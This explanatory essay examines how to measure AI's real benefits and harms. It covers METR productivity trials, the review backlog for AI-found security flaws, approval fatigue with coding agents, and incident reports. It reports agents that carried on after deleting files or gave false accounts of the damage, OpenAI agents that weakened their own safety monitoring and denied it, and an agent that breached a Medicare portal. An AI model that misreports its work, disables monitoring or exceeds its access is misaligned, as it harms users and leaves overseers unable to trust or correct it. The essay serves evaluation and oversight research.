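METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these estimates show, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't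 want to do them unaided.

A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if programmers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would then save 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds 25 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only about 17%.

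AI can also speed up work more than it raises the work's value. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People use AI for less important tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard. Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

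### Review as a limit on useful output

If people have to check an agent's work before using it, their time limits how much of it they can use. Suppose an agent proposes 400 changes to a company's software each week, 80% of them good, and staff have time to check 100. If they pick changes at random and judge each one correctly, they accept about 80.

| | Changes checked | Good changes accepted | Gain |
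|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent and staff | 100 | 80 | |
| Better agent (90% good) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Twice as much review | 200 | 160 | 80 |

Even a perfect agent would add only 20 accepted changes a week, because staff would still check only 100. As with the prediction-access ratio, the right choice depends on cost. If each check takes 15 minutes, doubling review takes 25 more hours of staff time a week. The better agent is better value only if it costs less than an eighth as much as that time, or about three hours of staff pay. Halving the time per check, for example with a test showing that the change works, would add as many accepted changes as doubling the staff.

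Better quality is worth much more if it lets staff stop checking changes. Accepting the other 300 changes without review would add 240 good changes and 60 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from one bad change is less than the benefit from four good ones. With the better agent, it would add 270 good changes and 30 bad ones, so the harm from a bad change would have to be less than the benefit from nine good ones. If 99% of changes were good, that number would rise to 99. A company whose worst changes could take down its payment system would still have to check every change.

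### The backlog of AI-found software flaws

A backlog of this kind has built up in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
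| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, possibly including false positives | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. They would have confirmed 367 more flaws if the models had made no mistakes, and about 6,000 more if they had reviewed twice as many findings at the same confirmation rate. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". But faster review by the firms would mostly have shifted the backlog to the maintainers, who had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

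Critics count even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of VulnCheck's breakdown: Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, had yet to report 193 and had withdrawn 419, while 1,654 were duplicates.

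VulnCheck counts 217 fixed flaws and Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the first number covers only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the second includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The share fixed is about 4% on VulnCheck's count and 12% on Anthropic's. Both shares will look low for a while even if maintainers work quickly, because Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries in the eight weeks before the count.

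Maintainers fell further behind after May, even though they fixed a larger share of the reported flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to company figures quoted in a message archived by Openwall (2026). By November, the share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, maintainers received roughly 150 reports and fixed 23 each week. The number they received was actually higher, because Anthropic stopped counting reports that duplicated its own earlier ones (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

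Anthropic has since offered to let maintainers do the first review themselves. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a scanner that projects can sign up for. According to Poireault, the company has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for every report. Maintainers with time to review them get reports sooner, but others who sign up get more work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck says that of the first 34, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Of the 25 it had assessed, 24% were real, compared with the security firms' 94.2%. The firms count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it, which may explain part of the gap.

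The models' own severity ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to read first, because the models rate so many flaws as urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Fixing flaws is also only a step towards preventing attacks. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It treats this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the dangerous ones in time. Choosing between these explanations would require estimating how many attacks would have happened without the project. The public figures also omit flaws that partner companies found in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than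 five times as many patches as usual.

Both critics have interests of their own. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that checks each finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 96 of the 120 flaws his project reported, or 80%. Anthropic's share is much lower, but maintainers have fixed 629 of the flaws it reported. Checking findings first saves maintainers' time but limits how many flaws a project can report.

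### Approving an agent's actions

A report can sit unread for months without changing the maintainers' software, but a person supervising a coding agent has to answer while the agent waits. Most coding agents ask for permission before they run certain commands, and one session can produce hundreds of requests. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading these requests and approve them all.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, covering 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and checked its work.

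Weak human review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting that some users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

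These counts show that people switch off approval and that agents then sometimes do damage, but not how much switching it off raises the risk. Auto-approval played a part in 28% of the reports. If users also ran 28% of all sessions with auto-approval, it would be no more common in the reports than in general use. If they ran only 5% of sessions that way, the setting would look very dangerous. Zhong and colleagues had no data on how common auto-approval was across all sessions.

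The evidence that people tire of reading approval requests is mostly indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, from August 2026, argues that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. The paper relies on decades of automation research, programmers' self-reports and, for one of its proposed tests, the study of reminders in New York clinics. It contains no new measurements of people approving agents' actions. Zhong and colleagues likewise take the idea of fatigue from psychology and computer security. The one direct measurement here of people checking AI output comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers rejected more than half of the tools' suggestions, but they were experts working on projects they cared about.

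The comparison with hospital alerts is reasonable, but inattention has the opposite effect with agents. A tired user who approves a request lets the agent act, whereas a tired nurse who dismisses an alert leaves the patient's care as it was. Harmful requests are also probably much rarer than true alerts, so a user who approves everything will almost always be right but will stop no harm.

For the same reason, a company can't tell whether people are paying attention from the approval rate in its usage logs alone, because careful and careless users would both approve almost everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them. If a company planted 20 harmful requests and its staff refused five, their sensitivity would be 25%, however high their approval rate. Planted errors make harmful requests more common, though, so staff who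 know about the test may be more alert than usual. The paper also suggests checking whether people spend less time on each request as a session goes on.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

Unlike simulated benchmarks, incident reports can show what happens after an agent makes a serious mistake. Zhong and colleagues analysed the consequences in the 207 reports that involved harm or a demonstrated attack. About 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached files outside the project the agent was working on. Where they could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

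Agents did not reliably report the damage. In 68% of cases where their response was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% they gave a false account. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published a list of 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents in two further cases had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. Such cases matter even if no data is destroyed, because weaker monitoring makes later mistakes harder to notice.

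In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An evaluation that counted only lost or altered records would rate the breach as almost harmless, because it would leave out the unauthorized access and the three months in which the government could not respond.

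None of these lists gives a rate of harm. For that, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of harmful ones came to light:

harm per task = published incidents / (share of incidents published × number of tasks)

If OpenAI's agents had carried out a million tasks and the company had published every incident, 19 incidents would be a rate of about one in 53,000 tasks. With a billion tasks, the rate would be about one in 53 million. If the company had found and published only a tenth of the incidents, either rate would be ten times as high.

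Comparing products by their number of incidents fails for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about OpenAI's Codex and 28 about Copilot, but a product can lead the count because it has more users, or because its users file more public bug reports. The 40% share for permanent loss is probably too high, because somebody who loses a year of work is more likely to post about it than somebody who restores a file in two minutes. Silent leaks are probably undercounted, because victims can't report what they haven't noticed. The study's cases of silent leaks came from security researchers.

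### What a consequence-based evaluation would record

To judge an agent by the consequences of its actions, a company would have to record every run, including those where nothing went wrong. The table shows what the company might record for one invented task, where a user asks an agent to archive old invoices.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes made | Moved 212 files and deleted 3 |
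| Permission | The user asked for the moves but not the deletions |
| Severity | One deleted file was the only copy of an unpaid $4,000 invoice |
| Reversibility | Staff restored two files in 20 minutes and could not recover the third |
| Review time | 15 minutes |
| What would have happened without the agent | A clerk would have taken 90 minutes and deleted nothing |

The agent finished the task and saved 55 minutes of work, but it may have cost the company $4,000.

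The same records from many runs show whether an agent is worth using. Suppose that over 1,000 tasks an agent saves 500 hours of work before any checking. Staff spend 100 hours reviewing the tasks, at six minutes each, and 40 hours reversing unauthorised changes. One permanent loss does damage equivalent to 200 hours of work. The company is 160 hours better off. If review took 16 minutes per task, the company would be slightly worse off than with no agent, even though the agent's success rate would be the same.

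The list of changes should come from the computer's own records, since agents often fail to report damage. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and shows the user what changed instead of which commands ran. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents given this information undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the file system required fewer responses from the user without lowering the success rate. Restoring files can't undo some harms, such as an agent sending a password to an attacker, so the system requires the user's permission before an agent can read files that contain passwords.

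Permission is harder to record because it depends on what the user meant. SABENCH's lists of permitted changes work for tasks written in advance, but for real requests a company would need reviewers to judge a sample afterwards, ideally without knowing how each run turned out.

It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the agent, and the 2025 trial showed that guesses are unreliable. Randomising which tasks use the agent works only if people will still do some tasks unaided. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and randomising people instead of tasks. A company that can't persuade staff to give up agents could still randomise which agent they use, or whether a person approves each action. That would show which arrangement is better, but not whether either is better than no agent.

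### Whether consequences are too slow, disputed and lucky to measure

A developer might object to choosing a model by the consequences of its actions. Like the results of medical trials, these may take so long to appear that a newer model has already replaced the one under study. People also dispute them. Anthropic and VulnCheck counted different numbers of fixed flaws from the same public records, and Claude's ratings of how serious the flaws were differed from the maintainers'. Consequences also depend partly on luck. If two agents make the same mistake and delete a folder, only the one working on a computer without a backup causes a permanent loss. A benchmark, by contrast, gives every model the same tasks and produces a score within hours.

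Luck is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because it matters less over many runs and a company can record mistakes as well as losses. Suppose one folder in ten has no backup. An agent that wrongly deletes five folders in a month has a 59% chance of causing no permanent loss, so a company that counted only losses would usually miss the problem. If it recorded all five deletions and knew how many folders lacked backups, it could expect a loss about every two months and act before the first one.

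A company can measure review time and unauthorised changes on the day they occur, but the cost of repairs takes days or weeks to establish, and the number of prevented attacks may never be known. The company can use the quick measures to choose a model as long as somebody later checks that they predict the slow ones. If agents that made fewer unauthorised changes still caused just as much lost work, the company would need a different early measure.

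Separate records make disputes easier to settle. Cornelißen could explain the gap between 217 and 629 because Anthropic publishes and defines each stage of its count. A single score for the project's benefit would have hidden the disagreement.

The objection to measuring harm in real use is strongest for rare disasters. Developers shouldn't wait for agents to delete a hospital's records to learn how often that happens, and thousands of clean runs can't rule out a rare disaster, whether in real use or on a benchmark. For such harms, developers have to test agents in simulations, limit what the agents can access, and use field records to check whether the simulated mistakes resemble those in real use.
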